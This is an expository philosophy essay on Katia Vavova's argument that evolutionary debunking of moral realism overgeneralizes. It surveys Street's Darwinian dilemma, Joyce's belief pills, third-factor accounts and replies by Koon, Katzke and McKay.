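# Vavova's objection that evolutionary debunking of moral realism overgeneralizes

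## The evolutionary argument against moral realism

Evolutionary debunking arguments start from the claim that natural selection did much to shape our moral beliefs, favoring those that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not they were true. Debunkers conclude that if there are moral truths independent of us, we cannot rationally hold the moral beliefs we have. In several papers between 2014 and 2021, Katia Vavova, a philosopher at Mount Holyoke College, argued on two grounds that debunkers call too much into question. A debunker may demand a reason to think our moral beliefs are true that does not rest on moral beliefs. Perception could not meet the equivalent demand, so if moral beliefs fail this test, all our beliefs fail it. A debunker may instead offer evidence that our moral beliefs are false. Vavova argues that this counts as evidence only for someone who already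 accepts some moral claims, which the debunker does not allow.

### What realists hold, and why it exposes them

Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone believes or wants. Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, divides it into three claims: sincere moral judgments express beliefs, some of those beliefs are true, and no one's attitudes, even an idealized agent's, make them true. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, counts four, adding that we should read moral language literally. Debunkers focus on the claim that moral truths are independent of anyone's attitudes.

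Moral realists can accept that some moral truths depend partly on a person's attitudes. Sharon Street, whose 2006 paper *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* presents the debunking argument Vavova mostly has in view, gives the example of Hitler. Whether Hitler was depraved depended on his attitudes, since he would not have been depraved if he had valued peace and human rights. But realists hold that, given what he did value, he was depraved whatever he or anyone else thinks about it, now or after reflection. Antirealists hold that such truths depend in some way on our attitudes as a whole, though they can still allow for mistakes. On one antirealist view that Street (2006) describes, you have a reason to do something if you would judge that you do once you had brought all your value judgments into balance with one another. You could easily be wrong today about what you would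 then judge, but there is no further truth about your reasons, independent of your attitudes as a whole, for you to be wrong about.

Antirealists who think that our values, or some refined version of them, determine what is valuable need not worry much about where those values came from. Realists hold that moral truths do not depend on our attitudes, which means our attitudes could be entirely mistaken. It is therefore fair to ask realists why we should expect our attitudes to match the moral truths.

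### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street's target is realism about all evaluative truths, not only moral ones. These are truths about what is good, right or supported by reasons, though most of the debate concerns morality. Her conclusion is conditional on the evolutionary facts being roughly as she speculates.

Street's first premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on the content of our value judgments. People nearly everywhere accept that you have reason to do what helps you survive, that you owe more to your own children than to strangers, and that you should repay those who treat you well. The opposite judgments are rare across times and cultures. We should expect this pattern if selection had been at work, since a creature that took danger to its life as a reason for acting would seek out danger and leave few descendants who shared its outlook. Street adds that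 chimpanzees seem to treat grooming or shared food as calling for a favor in return.

On Street's account, people inherited older, wordless tendencies to feel that one thing calls for another, like the pull a bird feels toward feeding its young, rather than opinions themselves. Those tendencies then shaped the judgments we put into words. To support this second step, Street asks what we would believe if the tendencies had been different. Had we evolved more as lions did, males would often feel that the situation demanded killing another male's offspring, and females would hold no grudge and would soon be receptive to the killer. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, adds a much older example from Darwin, who wrote in 1871 that if human beings had developed under the conditions of hive-bees, unmarried women would regard killing their brothers as a sacred duty, mothers would try to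 kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. Street grants that culture and reflection have also influenced our evaluative judgments, but she holds that selection has "saturated" the whole system of them.

The dilemma follows. What relation does the realist see between these selective pressures and the independent truths?

Suppose the realist answers that the evolutionary influences on our values have no relation to the truths about value. Street says we are then like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer. The boat could get there only by luck, and Street concludes that most of our value judgments are off track. She argues that reflection would not correct them, because it always means testing some value judgments against others, and if all of them are contaminated, then the judgments we test with are contaminated too.

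Suppose instead that there is a relation between selective pressures and evaluative truths. The natural proposal, which Street calls the tracking account, is that perceiving these truths helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. She treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. Judging that you should care for your children leads you to care for them, so more of them survive, whether or not the judgment is true. The simpler hypothesis also explains tendencies that are hard to explain on the tracking account, such as the widespread tendency to favor one's own group over outsiders, which many of us now think unjustified. Beliefs about fires and predators are different, because we cannot explain why it helped our ancestors to believe that a predator was coming without supposing that predators sometimes were.

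Street holds that these are the realist's only options. Defenders of third-factor accounts disagree, arguing that selection could have led us to some moral truths indirectly.

### Skepticism or the end of realism

If the argument works, realism implies that our moral beliefs are mostly unjustified. Realists who keep their view must then accept moral skepticism. Anyone who finds that skepticism absurd can instead treat the argument as a reductio of realism, as Street does. She thinks many of our value judgments are true, but that realism is wrong about what makes them true. On her view, creatures began to value things because valuing them helped them survive, and value depends on that valuing, so luck isn't needed to explain why what we value overlaps with what is valuable.

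Richard Joyce's version, in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), aims instead to show that ordinary people's moral judgments lack justification, and he offers no rival theory on which they are justified. Sinclair's *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology* examines Joyce's best-known illustration at length. In it, you have always believed that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, but then discover that someone once slipped you a pill that produces this belief, and that another pill would have made you believe he won. Joyce thinks this discovery puts your belief on "the dubious list" until you find better support for it, though it does not show that the belief is false.

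Street's evolutionary story is about the content of our judgments, while Joyce's is also different in being about our capacity to make moral judgments at all. He thinks this capacity evolved because a sense of being morally bound helped people resist short-term temptations and keep cooperating. One objection is that a capacity is not a belief, so evolution has not acted like a pill that causes a particular belief. Joyce replies that beliefs would be no better justified if a pill made people form beliefs about Napoleon in general and random features of their surroundings determined which ones.

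Vavova argues mainly with Street, and her objections do not automatically apply to Joyce. In the 2006 passage that Sinclair quotes, Joyce concludes that we have no grounds "one way or another" for our moral beliefs. Street concludes in the same year that, if realism is true, most of our value judgments are probably off track. Vavova distinguishes lacking a reason to think a belief true from having a reason to think it false, and builds a separate debunking argument on each, with principles she names No Good and Good.

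### Why the debunker needs an independence requirement

The quickest reply to this argument is that we were lucky, since evolution led us to believe that pain is bad, and pain is bad. Derek Parfit and Ronald Dworkin have said something close to this. Parfit wrote that even if evolution gave us our beliefs about pain and about the well-being of our children, those beliefs correspond to independent truths, since pain really is bad. Dworkin, discussing an analogous challenge, suggested that we simply count the match as luck.

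If such replies are allowed, the debunker's argument can't get started, because any belief could be used to defend itself in the same way. The debunker therefore needs an independence requirement, which says that a belief that has been called into question may not be used to judge its own reliability. Street calls the realist's reply "trivially question-begging". Vavova shares the suspicion, and in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* she compares the lucky realist to a dogmatist who reasons that, since he knows something is true, any evidence against it must be misleading and he can ignore it.

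The rule can be met in ordinary cases. Shafer-Landau gives the example of a woman whose beliefs on some topic came from brainwashing. She may keep them if she also has good evidence that the brainwashing did not affect. He thinks the debunker has to add that there is no such independent evidence in morality, because we can confirm that our moral faculties are reliable only by appealing to moral beliefs they have produced. Without that addition, a realist could accept the whole evolutionary story and check our moral beliefs by other means.

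The requirement itself is less clearly justified. Vavova observes that debunkers rely on it without defending it, and that its explicit defenders, such as Adam Elga and David Christensen, were writing about a different problem, how to respond when someone you respect disagrees with you. She still finds it plausible and grants it in her earlier work. Vavova's *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* (2021) instead leaves open whether moral assumptions are allowed and argues that the debunker fails either way.

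### The optometrist and the skeptic

Philosophers have long argued for skepticism, and most people dismiss their arguments, so the evolutionary debunking argument must differ from these if evolution is to add anything. Vavova (2014), in *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, sets three conditions. The argument must be empirical, so that it depends on a claim about the origins of our beliefs. It must be targeted, threatening realists' moral beliefs but not their other beliefs or anything non-realists believe. And it must be epistemological, concluding that we cannot know moral truths while leaving open whether there are any.

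Vavova's example starts with your belief that the wall in front of you is green. An optometrist tells you that you may be wrong because her tests suggest you have blue-green colorblindness. A skeptic tells you that you may be wrong because all your senses might be deceiving you. Both challenges are epistemological, but only the optometrist has evidence, and it bears on your color vision, not on your hearing or arithmetic.

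We treat the skeptic and the optometrist differently, and Vavova thinks we are right to. The skeptic needs only to raise a possibility of error, which we must then rule out, whereas the optometrist has to show that you are likely to be colorblind, and if her tests find nothing you can stop worrying. The two also call for different answers. The philosopher G. E. Moore replied to the skeptic that he was surer of having hands than of any premise in the skeptic's argument, and some philosophers think this is a good reply. But nobody thinks you can answer an optometrist by insisting that the wall is green. Nor would it help to concede that you are colorblind but say you happened to get this wall right, unless you could check your judgment against something like a set of labeled color cards.

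Vavova advises the debunker to use the evolutionary story as an optometrist uses a test result, as evidence that a faculty is unreliable. The story need not be about evolution. Street herself says that her dilemma is "not distinctly Darwinian", since any large causal influence on our values would raise the same problem if the best account of it did not mention independent truths. Vavova can accept this, provided that the argument depends on some empirical claim.

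An argument can fail these conditions and still be sound, as a debunker might point out, and the first condition mostly concerns whether the challenge is new. The demand for a target matters more, at least to Street, because a reductio gives us a reason to drop realism only if dropping it removes the absurd result. If skepticism follows for antirealists too, or if our beliefs about tables and tigers are undermined along with our moral beliefs, then giving up realism achieves nothing. Joyce can accept moral skepticism for realists and antirealists alike, but even he needs a skepticism that doesn't extend to the science he argues from.

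Vavova grants the evolutionary story for the sake of argument. Levy and Levy (2020) dispute it in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*. They argue against both Street's hypothesis and Joyce's, partly because attitudes to matters such as slavery have changed far faster than natural selection works, and partly because supposedly universal norms against harm or incest vary a great deal between societies. Vavova sets this dispute aside because she is interested in whether such a story would undermine our moral beliefs if it were true. Even if realists refuted the evolutionary story, they would have answered only one kind of debunker, and another could propose a different suspect cause of our moral beliefs.

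## Why the argument may undermine every belief

Vavova finds two arguments in Street's writings for giving up our moral beliefs if natural selection shaped them without regard to their truth. Each rests on a different principle about rational belief. According to No Good, you cannot rationally maintain a belief if you have no good reason to think it is true. According to Good, you cannot rationally maintain a belief if you have good reason to think it is mistaken.

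The principles differ over who bears the burden of proof. Under No Good, whoever holds a belief must defend it, while under Good, the debunker must make a case against it. If nobody has a reason to offer on either side, No Good requires you to drop the belief and Good lets you keep it.

Street supports a principle like No Good by comparing two ways of acquiring a belief about President Hayes. You have reason to think the belief is true if you learned it at school, since competent teachers try to teach true things, but not if a hypnotist planted it. Street thinks evolution is more like a careless hypnotist than a teacher. Vavova accepts the comparison but denies that No Good explains it. This seems right, because someone who discovers she was hypnotized lacks a defense of her belief and has also learned something that counts against the way she acquired it.

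### How No Good reaches perception

The debunking argument that relies on No Good has four steps:

1. Evolution has influenced our evaluative beliefs.
2. So we have no good reason to think that those beliefs are true.
3. If we have no good reason to think a belief true, we cannot rationally maintain it (No Good).
4. So we cannot rationally maintain our evaluative beliefs.

Vavova grants the first two steps for the sake of argument. In the second step, a "good" reason has to be independent of the beliefs in question, or Parfit's reply about pain would succeed. For the conclusion to follow, "good reason" must mean the same in the third step, so No Good requires independent support for everything we believe.

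We cannot meet that demand for our senses. We can test our eyes against our ears because we trust our ears while we do it. But if all the senses are in question at once, we have to set aside everything we have learned through them, which leaves nothing to test them with. By No Good, we should then stop believing what we perceive. We should also give up the theory of evolution, since the evidence for it came through the senses, so the argument undermines its own first premise. The argument never needed that premise, because a skeptic can demand independent support for perception without mentioning its origin. And if nobody is justified in believing anything, moral realists have no special problem.

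Katzke, in *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, compares this to a case of Parfit's in which a whimsical despot orders us to show that a clock is right without assuming anything about what time it is. We could not do it, but our failure would not be evidence that the clock was wrong.

A debunker might reply that we need independent support only for beliefs that something has put in doubt. We normally trust clocks without checking them, but not after learning that someone set the hands at random. Whether this reply keeps the argument from undermining every belief depends on what puts a belief in doubt. If the mere possibility of error is enough, perception is still in doubt. Shafer-Landau raises this problem for Joyce's belief pill. He reads Joyce as saying that we must suspend judgment on morality because we cannot rule out that our moral beliefs came from a source indifferent to their truth.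 But we also cannot rule out that a demon or a manipulative neuroscientist produced almost any belief we have.

If only actual evidence of a bad source can put a belief in doubt, perception is safe, but the debunker has given up No Good. The principle that replaces it can differ slightly from Good. Learning about Joyce's pill, for instance, seems to give you a reason to doubt your belief without showing that it is false. Vavova's two principles don't make clear how to treat this intermediate case. A debunker could rely on it without casting doubt on perception, but would have to show that our moral beliefs do have a bad source.

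### One right morality among many

Street sometimes argues from numbers instead. We might have judged that infanticide is laudable, or that plants are worth more than people, and there is no end to the consistent outlooks one could build from such judgments. Vavova sets the argument out in six steps, which in terms of morality are roughly these:

1. Many coherent systems of moral belief are possible.
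2. Only one of them is right.
3. So the odds that mine is the right one are extremely low.
4. I have no evidence for mine that does not beg the question.
5. If the odds are that low and I have no such evidence, I cannot conclude that mine is right.
6. So I cannot conclude that mine is right.

No step of the argument mentions evolution or depends on the word "moral". Without that word, the argument shows equally well that a person cannot conclude that their beliefs as a whole are right. There are infinitely many ways for a person's beliefs to be coherent, stable and false, and in every case the beliefs would look fine to the person who held them.

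Shafer-Landau independently makes the same objection. Our senses have led us to a tiny share of the perceptual beliefs we might have had, so if we may not assume that any of them are true, they too are unlikely to be true. We could avoid this conclusion by assuming that our senses are mostly reliable, but he thinks realists may then assume the same about their moral faculties.

Shafer-Landau also argues that antirealists face the problem that our moral outlook is one of very many, whatever makes an outlook correct. Street answers that on her view, constructivism, moral truths are what follows from our attitudes by some correct procedure, so we can work them out without first assuming any of them. Shafer-Landau replies that she still has to know which procedure is correct, and that realists may be able to find a comparable starting point.

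The third step is questionable in any case. Holding one lottery ticket among a million makes you unlikely to win only if the tickets have similar chances, and the first two steps don't show that all coherent moralities are equally likely to be right. Vavova allows that a debunker could support the third step with the evolutionary story, which might help by suggesting that nothing steered us toward the right morality. But as Street presents the argument, the step rests entirely on how many coherent moralities there are.

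### What the usefulness of true beliefs can protect

Street exempts our beliefs about predators and cliffs from debunking because these beliefs helped our ancestors by being true. This doesn't answer the charge against No Good, because it assumes that there are predators and cliffs and that we evolved among them, which we know through the senses. If a realist may not defend moral beliefs by saying that survival is good, Street may not defend perception by saying that cliffs are dangerous.

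The defense works better in an argument based on Good, where the debunker has to produce evidence of error. The evolutionary story gives no evidence that our beliefs about bears and cliffs are mistaken. If anything, it leads us to expect that they are mostly accurate. Vavova uses this point to explain why an argument from evidence of error need not end in total skepticism.

Evolutionary usefulness can't justify every belief we would like to keep, since our ancestors didn't survive by having true beliefs about chemistry. But under Good, beliefs about chemistry don't need that justification. Shafer-Landau observes that selection gave us the brains we use to do chemistry but did not push us toward particular conclusions about it. Street thinks selection did push us toward particular values.

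### Tigers and reasons for belief

Street, in *Evolution and the Normativity of Epistemic Reasons* (2009), considers beliefs about epistemic reasons, which usefulness may not protect from debunking. An epistemic reason is a reason to believe something rather than to do something. For example, every tiger anyone has met so far ate meat, and we take this as a reason to believe that the next one will too. Street asks whether this fact is a reason independently of us or only because of our attitudes.

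On Street's account, the tendency to treat past cases as reasons spread because it led creatures to true beliefs about tigers and much else. Selection favored creatures that expected the next tiger to be carnivorous, for example. This explanation requires truths about tigers but no independent truths about reasons, so it is hard to see why those creatures would have grasped any. If Street is right, realists about epistemic reasons face the same problem as moral realists, and the debunker can attack evaluative realism as a whole.

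Vavova thinks an attack this broad defeats itself, even if it relies only on Good. The debunker wants to give us a reason to believe that we are mistaken about reasons for belief. But to accept it, we must trust Good and trust that the evolutionary story is a reason for doubt, and both are claims about what we have reason to believe. The debunker could allow us to keep some of our epistemic beliefs, but then realists may also keep their belief that past tigers are evidence about the next one, and use it to answer the argument.

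Street could say that she doesn't want anyone to give up their evaluative beliefs, since her argument is a reductio of realism. Vavova answers that the reductio still works only if skepticism follows from realism and science. It follows only if realists have good reason to think they are mistaken, and Vavova has argued that an attack on all evaluative beliefs can't give them one.

Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, sets out a general form of this objection and replies to it on the debunker's behalf. According to the objection, if the evolutionary argument discredits our moral beliefs, it also discredits our epistemic beliefs. We should then not accept the epistemic principle that the argument uses, and without that principle the argument does not discredit our moral beliefs.

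Koon first doubts that the argument carries over to epistemic beliefs. Many researchers now think that moral instincts evolved mainly to help people cooperate, but almost nobody has studied how our standards for evidence evolved. Koon advises debunkers not to rely on this lack of research, and offers two plausible hypotheses about what epistemic instincts evolved to do. They may have evolved to help us form true beliefs about our surroundings, or to help members of a group agree with one another. On either hypothesis, they did not evolve to discover independent truths about epistemic reasons. The reply therefore helps debunkers only temporarily, and Street cannot use it because she argues that selection did shape these judgments.

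In a second reply, Koon grants that evolution discredits our epistemic beliefs, but asks why this should rescue our moral ones. Koon imagines that Eric has just reached conclusions on some hard moral questions when he learns that he has taken Stopsucarin. This drug undetectably distorts all reasoning about normative matters, including what to believe. Eric decides to suspend judgment on the moral questions, which seems sensible. But an objection parallel to Vavova's would imply that he should keep his conclusions, because the drug also casts doubt on the principle that led him to suspend judgment. Koon thinks that Eric should suspend judgment on everything normative, including that principle, and that realists should do the same if evolution has discredited both kinds of belief.

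The case shows that confusion about epistemic reasons does not justify confidence about morality, but it is less clear that Eric has a reason for doubt. Koon concedes that Eric cannot be confident that he ought to suspend judgment, since this is also an epistemic judgment. One of Koon's suggestions is that the evidence about the drug undermines Eric's beliefs whether or not he can trust any principle implying that it does. Vavova would not accept this, because she requires the debunker's evidence to be good by our own standards. They disagree about whether evidence can count against your beliefs when you are not in a position to recognize that it does.

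The example is also persuasive partly because we have not taken Stopsucarin, so we can use our own judgment to see what Eric should do. If evolution has distorted everyone's epistemic judgment, no one has undistorted judgment to use in seeing what we should do.

Koon points out that most debunkers are not realists about epistemic reasons, and that evolution threatens epistemic beliefs only if epistemic truths are independent of us. Street denies that they are, and Joyce takes no position. Error theorists think that all normative claims are false, so they can't say that the debunker's epistemic principle is true. Koon suggests that they use the argument to show that the norms we accept conflict with one another.

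This reply makes Street's position consistent, since she can trust Good while arguing that realists are not entitled to do so. It also helps her reductio, which requires the skepticism to follow from realism rather than from her own view. Vavova can still argue that a reason realists could not recognize is no reason for them, which raises the disagreement over Eric again.

The escape also commits Street to the view that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes, which many people find harder to accept than the same view about what we have reason to do. One of her arguments for this view is that you do not really believe something unless you treat evidence of its truth as a reason to believe it. Her example is Ben, who grants that conditions on the moon make intelligent life there unlikely, but counts only what is amusing as a reason to believe either way. Street says Ben has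 no real belief on the matter. She infers that the link between evidence and reasons is not an independent truth that believers could get badly wrong.

A seminar handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), contains a good objection to this. When Ben considers the general claim that evidence gives us reasons, he might weigh the evidence in the ordinary way and still conclude that the claim is false. He would then have a real but mistaken belief. If so, this argument does not show that epistemic reasons depend on us, and Street has to rely on her evolutionary argument instead.

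### Narrower targets

A debunker can avoid these difficulties by attacking moral realism and leaving epistemic reasons alone. Vavova asks what would justify stopping there, since Street presents the two arguments as exact parallels. The lack of research on how epistemic norms evolved justifies it for now, though new findings could change that.

Joshua Greene and Peter Singer want to discredit only part of morality, namely deontological intuitions, such as that an act is wrong even though it would do more good than harm. Most people think that you may divert a runaway trolley toward one person to save five, but that you may not push someone in front of it to do so. On Greene and Singer's account, selection gave us an aversion to violence at close quarters, which is ancient, but not to killing by pulling a lever, which is new. They conclude that we should trust our utilitarian intuitions instead.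 Vavova thinks that the evolutionary story is either unnecessary or proves too much. If you already see no moral difference between pushing and pulling a lever, you have enough reason to distrust the intuition without it. If the evolutionary story is the only reason to distrust the intuition, it threatens utilitarianism too, because impartial concern for everyone may be a reasoned extension of an evolved concern for a few. Shafer-Landau adds that Singer exempts the intuition that it is bad when a person is killed, although an aversion to death is surely adaptive.

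Vavova draws from these cases a rule she calls the Inverse Rule of Debunking: "The potential strength of a debunking argument is inversely proportional to its ambition." An argument's strength, in her sense, is how much we would have to revise, and its ambition is the share of what we need to judge the evidence that it calls into question. The number of beliefs that survive matters little. If you had memorized the phone book, you would have thousands of unchallenged beliefs, but none would help you tell whether you were wrong about morality.

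Vavova thinks disagreement works the same way. If Anne shares your moral outlook but disagrees with you about abortion, you should take her seriously, because you have enough common ground to find out who is wrong. If Clarisse disagrees with you about every moral question, her view of abortion gives you much less reason to reconsider yours. Vavova's example of debunking that can succeed is similarly modest. In studies of hiring, people preferred candidates with stereotypically white names to those with stereotypically black names, even when their CVs were otherwise identical. We already think that a name is irrelevant to how well someone would do a job, so we have good reason to distrust such preferences, however they arose.

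The rule implies that evidence of a more pervasive bad influence should worry us less, which Vavova admits may seem counterintuitive. A drug that distorted only Eric's views on abortion would give him a clear reason to doubt those views, and it would be strange if a drug that distorted all his normative judgments gave him less reason to doubt them. Vavova can explain this by saying that the stronger drug leaves Eric less able to tell what his evidence supports, but Koon would reply that this makes Eric's position worse.

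## Whether moral error can be shown without assuming moral truths

A debunker who attacks only our moral beliefs leaves our standards of evidence alone, and so can at least appeal to Good. Vavova argues that this debunker fails too, because nobody can find evidence of moral error without relying on some moral beliefs. She first made the argument in 2014, and her fuller 2021 version begins by stating the debunker's case as strongly as she can.

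### From influence to error

As Vavova now sets it out, the case has seven steps:

1. Evolutionary forces influenced our moral beliefs.
2. Those forces select for fitness, not moral truth.
3. So a process that selects for fitness, not moral truth, influenced our moral beliefs.
4. The true moral beliefs and the adaptive moral beliefs come apart (Gap).
5. So our moral beliefs reflect the influence of an epistemically bad process.
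6. If a belief reflects the influence of an epistemically bad process, it is likely to be mistaken.
7. So our moral beliefs are likely to be mistaken.

The first three steps don't undermine our moral beliefs by themselves, since they apply equally to our beliefs about cliffs and bears, which are adaptive because they are mostly true. Gap makes morality different. Vavova thinks almost everyone accepts it, since it is only the claim that morality is about more than maximizing fitness. Having as many babies as possible might be good for our genes, but we don't think morality requires it.

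Gap does not specify how much the two sets of beliefs differ, and the argument succeeds only if they differ greatly. Someone who thinks that evolution misled us about strangers and family size, but about little else, accepts Gap and has no reason to conclude that most of our moral beliefs are mistaken.

The 2021 version no longer relies on the independence requirement or assumes realism. The 2014 version assumed realism because that was the view under attack. None of the 2021 version's seven steps says that moral truths are independent of our attitudes, so Vavova concludes that many antirealists are vulnerable too, and that the argument cannot easily serve as a reductio of realism alone. Katzke objects that the fifth step contains a hidden realist assumption, since Street need not worry about where our attitudes came from.

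Katzke seems to be right about this. Our evolved attitudes, once made consistent, may well imply that we should not have as many babies as possible. Street can therefore accept Gap without thinking that evolution cut us off from moral truth. But the dilemma Vavova goes on to pose is meant to protect anyone the argument threatens, so it doesn't depend on who that is.

### The dilemma

If we may use moral beliefs in answering the debunker, realists can offer a third-factor account, which links evolution to moral truth through something that evolution favors and that is also good. David Enoch's third factor is survival. Evolution led us to think that survival is good because creatures that thought so tended to survive. Survival is at least somewhat good, so this belief is true, even though nobody had to perceive a moral truth to form it. Knut Skarsaune's account starts from the badness of pain,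 and Erik Wielenberg's from the assumption that creatures like us have rights.

These accounts are compatible with Gap. On these accounts, many adaptive moral beliefs may be false, but we can identify some true ones and use them to find and correct our mistakes elsewhere. Vavova thinks it would be enough to assume that we generally have a reason not to do what causes pain.

Debunkers reply that this assumption begs the question. Vavova mentions an answer from Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau, who argue that some substantive moral claims, which they call "moral fixed points", are also conceptual truths, so nobody could reject them and still think competently about morality. If the badness of pain is a fixed point, assuming it hardly begs the question, because without it we would no longer be talking about morality.

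McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, gives two reasons to doubt this answer. First, conceptual truths don't establish what exists. It may be a conceptual truth that mermaids have tails, but there are no mermaids. Similarly, it may be a conceptual truth that cruelty is wrong even if nothing is cruel in the morally loaded sense. Second, error theorists understand moral concepts as well as anyone and still reject the fixed points. The first reason works less well for pain, which certainly exists. But for "pain is bad" to be a conceptual truth, the meanings of the words alone would have to link a natural fact to a moral one, and McKay doubts that any such link can be found.

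If we may not use moral beliefs, realists can't give their reply, but the debunker can't support Gap either. Vavova illustrates this with racism. On some evolutionary explanations, distrusting people who look different was adaptive. We think the adaptive belief differs from the true one here only because we already believe that racial discrimination is wrong. If we have to set such beliefs aside, morality could be about anything. It could require us to throw ourselves off cliffs, or to do exactly what evolution favors.

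Vavova compares our position to being shown two sealed boxes and asked how likely they are to contain the same sort of thing. We could work toward an answer by asking whether the contents are fluffy, sharp or cold, but if we can't ask anything, we have no idea what the chances are. In the moral case one box is open, since we know roughly what evolution favors, but this doesn't help unless we also know something about the other box.

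Vavova allows the debunker some formal assumptions, for example that morality concerns right and wrong acts, or that moral truths are independent of our attitudes. She thinks no such assumption will yield Gap, though she admits she can't prove it.

Vavova claims only to have blocked one kind of attack. The dilemma gives us no reason to think that our moral beliefs are true.

### Letting the realist supply Gap

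Katzke suggests that the debunker can suspend judgment on Gap, because only the realist has to accept it. If realists accept Gap, the argument discredits their moral beliefs, including Gap. If they give up Gap, the argument no longer works, so they can believe Gap again, and the argument works again. Katzke concludes that realism is unstable, except for someone like his imaginary Gabe, a realist who thinks that whatever is most evolutionarily advantageous is right.

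It is fair to use an opponent's own premise to refute them. But realists accept Gap because of their other moral beliefs, such as the belief that racism is wrong, and the first half of the dilemma lets them use those beliefs to correct for evolution's influence. They can consistently think that evolution misled us about outsiders but not about pain. Katzke could rule out this defense by invoking the independence requirement, which Katzke's version of the argument keeps, but that requirement would also prevent realists from using Gap against themselves.

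Katzke also suggests that Street could assert Gap in an antirealist sense, which would make it true on Street's own view of moral truth. But Street's argument is about what follows if realists are right about moral truth, so she needs to know whether the adaptive beliefs match the truths that realists believe in.

### How much self-correction is possible

If realists may use some moral beliefs to correct others, it matters how much they can correct. William FitzPatrick thinks that careful reflection can free our moral thinking from evolution's influence. On his account, we believe that the Taliban's treatment of girls is wrong because we see that it is cruel and unjust and that these features make it wrong. Like Street, McKay replies that reflection has to start from an evolved sense of what counts against an act.

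McKay imagines a scientist who learns that incompetent assistants have supplied inaccurate data. One of the assistants says not to worry, because careful reflection will still lead to the right conclusions. Reflection won't do that unless the scientist has good information from another source, and McKay argues that in morality there is no other source.

Realists might look for moral beliefs that evolution did not shape. Shafer-Landau proposes identifying them by asking which moral beliefs are not adaptive. The belief that all people have equal moral worth, for example, gives no obvious advantage to those who hold it. McKay answers that natural selection is also what normally makes our faculties accurate, so we have less reason to trust a moral belief that natural selection did not shape. A cultural origin does not help either, because ideas spread when they lead people to have more children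 or to conquer their neighbors, whether or not the ideas are true.

McKay's argument does not refute the first half of Vavova's dilemma. If we may assume that pain is bad, then some of the scientist's data are good, and the scientist knows which. But the argument shows how much depends on the starting assumptions. The claim that causing pain is generally a reason against an act does not imply that a stranger's pain matters as much as your child's, or that you may break a promise to prevent a little pain. Vavova says that we can correct our mistakes, but she doesn't show that her one modest assumption would let us correct many of them.

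### Names from a hat

Sometimes it seems that we can tell a method is bad without knowing anything about its subject. Vavova considers someone who knows nothing about American politics and tries to find out who the 19th president was by drawing from a hat that holds the names of all 45 presidents. The chance of drawing the right name is about 2%. A debunker could say that evolution gave us our moral beliefs in much the same way.

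Vavova answers that this person knows more than it seems. They know that no magnet pulls their hand toward the right slip, and that what they draw has no effect on who was president. The debunker would need to show that evolution is equally unconnected to moral truth, which Vavova thinks requires moral assumptions. Sinclair makes a related point about Joyce's belief pills. We distrust the belief about Napoleon that the pill produced because we assume that Napoleon had nothing to do with the pill. If a pill gave you beliefs about something called X, and you had no idea what X was, you couldn't make that assumption, because X might be what the pill is made of.

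But these cases assume little. You can know that drawing a slip doesn't affect history without knowing which president came when. Whoever the 19th president was, the chance of drawing that name was one in 45. Realists hold that moral truth doesn't depend on what evolution led us to believe, and Vavova lets the debunker assume this. The debunker would still have to show that evolution had a poor chance of leading us to the truth, whatever the truth is.

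Koon tries to show that moral error can be shown without assuming moral truths. Koon attributes to Vavova the principle that you can't show that you are unreliable about a subject without knowing or assuming something about it, and offers several counterexamples. In one, a child named Madeleine hears the phrase "morphic resonance field" on a science-fiction show. She asks her father whether she can reliably tell where these fields are, and he says no. She now has good reason to distrust her judgment about them, though she has no idea what they are. In another, Luke, who was born with a disease that makes him unable to perceive moral considerations, asks his mother whether he is a reliable judge of what is moral, and she also says no.

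These cases refute the principle as Koon states it, but they don't help the debunker much. Madeleine relies on her father because she assumes he knows about the subject. Koon replies that she should believe him even if he is making it up, as long as she reasonably trusts him. That is true, but nobody is in a position to tell all of humanity that its moral judgment is unreliable, and evolutionary biologists don't claim to be experts on moral truth.

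Koon's other cases concern the origins of beliefs. In one, Marcus discovers that all his beliefs about morphic resonance fields come from a microchip that corrupt neuroscientists put in his brain to swindle him out of his inheritance. In another, we learn that aliens implanted our moral instincts to make us obedient. Koon thinks we should then distrust our moral judgment and suspend belief about what morality requires.

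One might object that this assumes morality doesn't require obeying aliens. Koon answers that we don't have to assume this. We can leave the possibility open, as long as we don't give it much more weight than any other specific hypothesis about morality.

Koon thinks that if you have no idea what morality is like, you should spread your confidence over many hypotheses, which makes it unlikely that the aliens happened to steer us toward true moral beliefs. Vavova, by contrast, thinks that someone facing two sealed boxes has no basis for estimating whether their contents match. The principle of indifference is the rule that you should spread your confidence evenly when you have no reason to favor any possibility. It is controversial because its results depend on how you divide up the possibilities. If you divide them into "same" and "different", the boxes have an even chance of matching, but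 if you list every kind of thing that might be inside, a match looks very unlikely.

### Evolution as roulette

Koon also argues from an analogy with roulette. Where the ball lands depends on tiny differences in how the croupier spins the wheel and throws the ball, and Koon thinks our moral instincts depended in the same way on small differences in our ancestors' genes and surroundings. This argument doesn't rely on spreading our confidence over hypotheses about morality.

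Koon's example is chimpanzees and bonobos, which share 99.6% of their genes. Male chimpanzees dominate their groups and are often violent, while coalitions of females lead the more peaceful bonobos. The primatologist Richard Wrangham attributes the difference to gorillas. Chimpanzees evolved north of the Congo River, where they competed with gorillas for food, and bonobos evolved south of it, where there were no gorillas. Koon argues that if a few thousand gorillas could make so much difference, slightly different conditions could have given us very different moral beliefs.

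Suppose each pocket of a roulette wheel stands for a different set of moral beliefs, and that these sets largely contradict one another. Most of them must contain many false beliefs, whatever the moral truth is, so a set we got by spinning the wheel is likely to be unreliable. Unlike the argument that merely counts possible moralities, this one rests on a claim about how we evolved. It also does not cast doubt on perception, since creatures with a slightly different history would still have needed accurate beliefs about cliffs.

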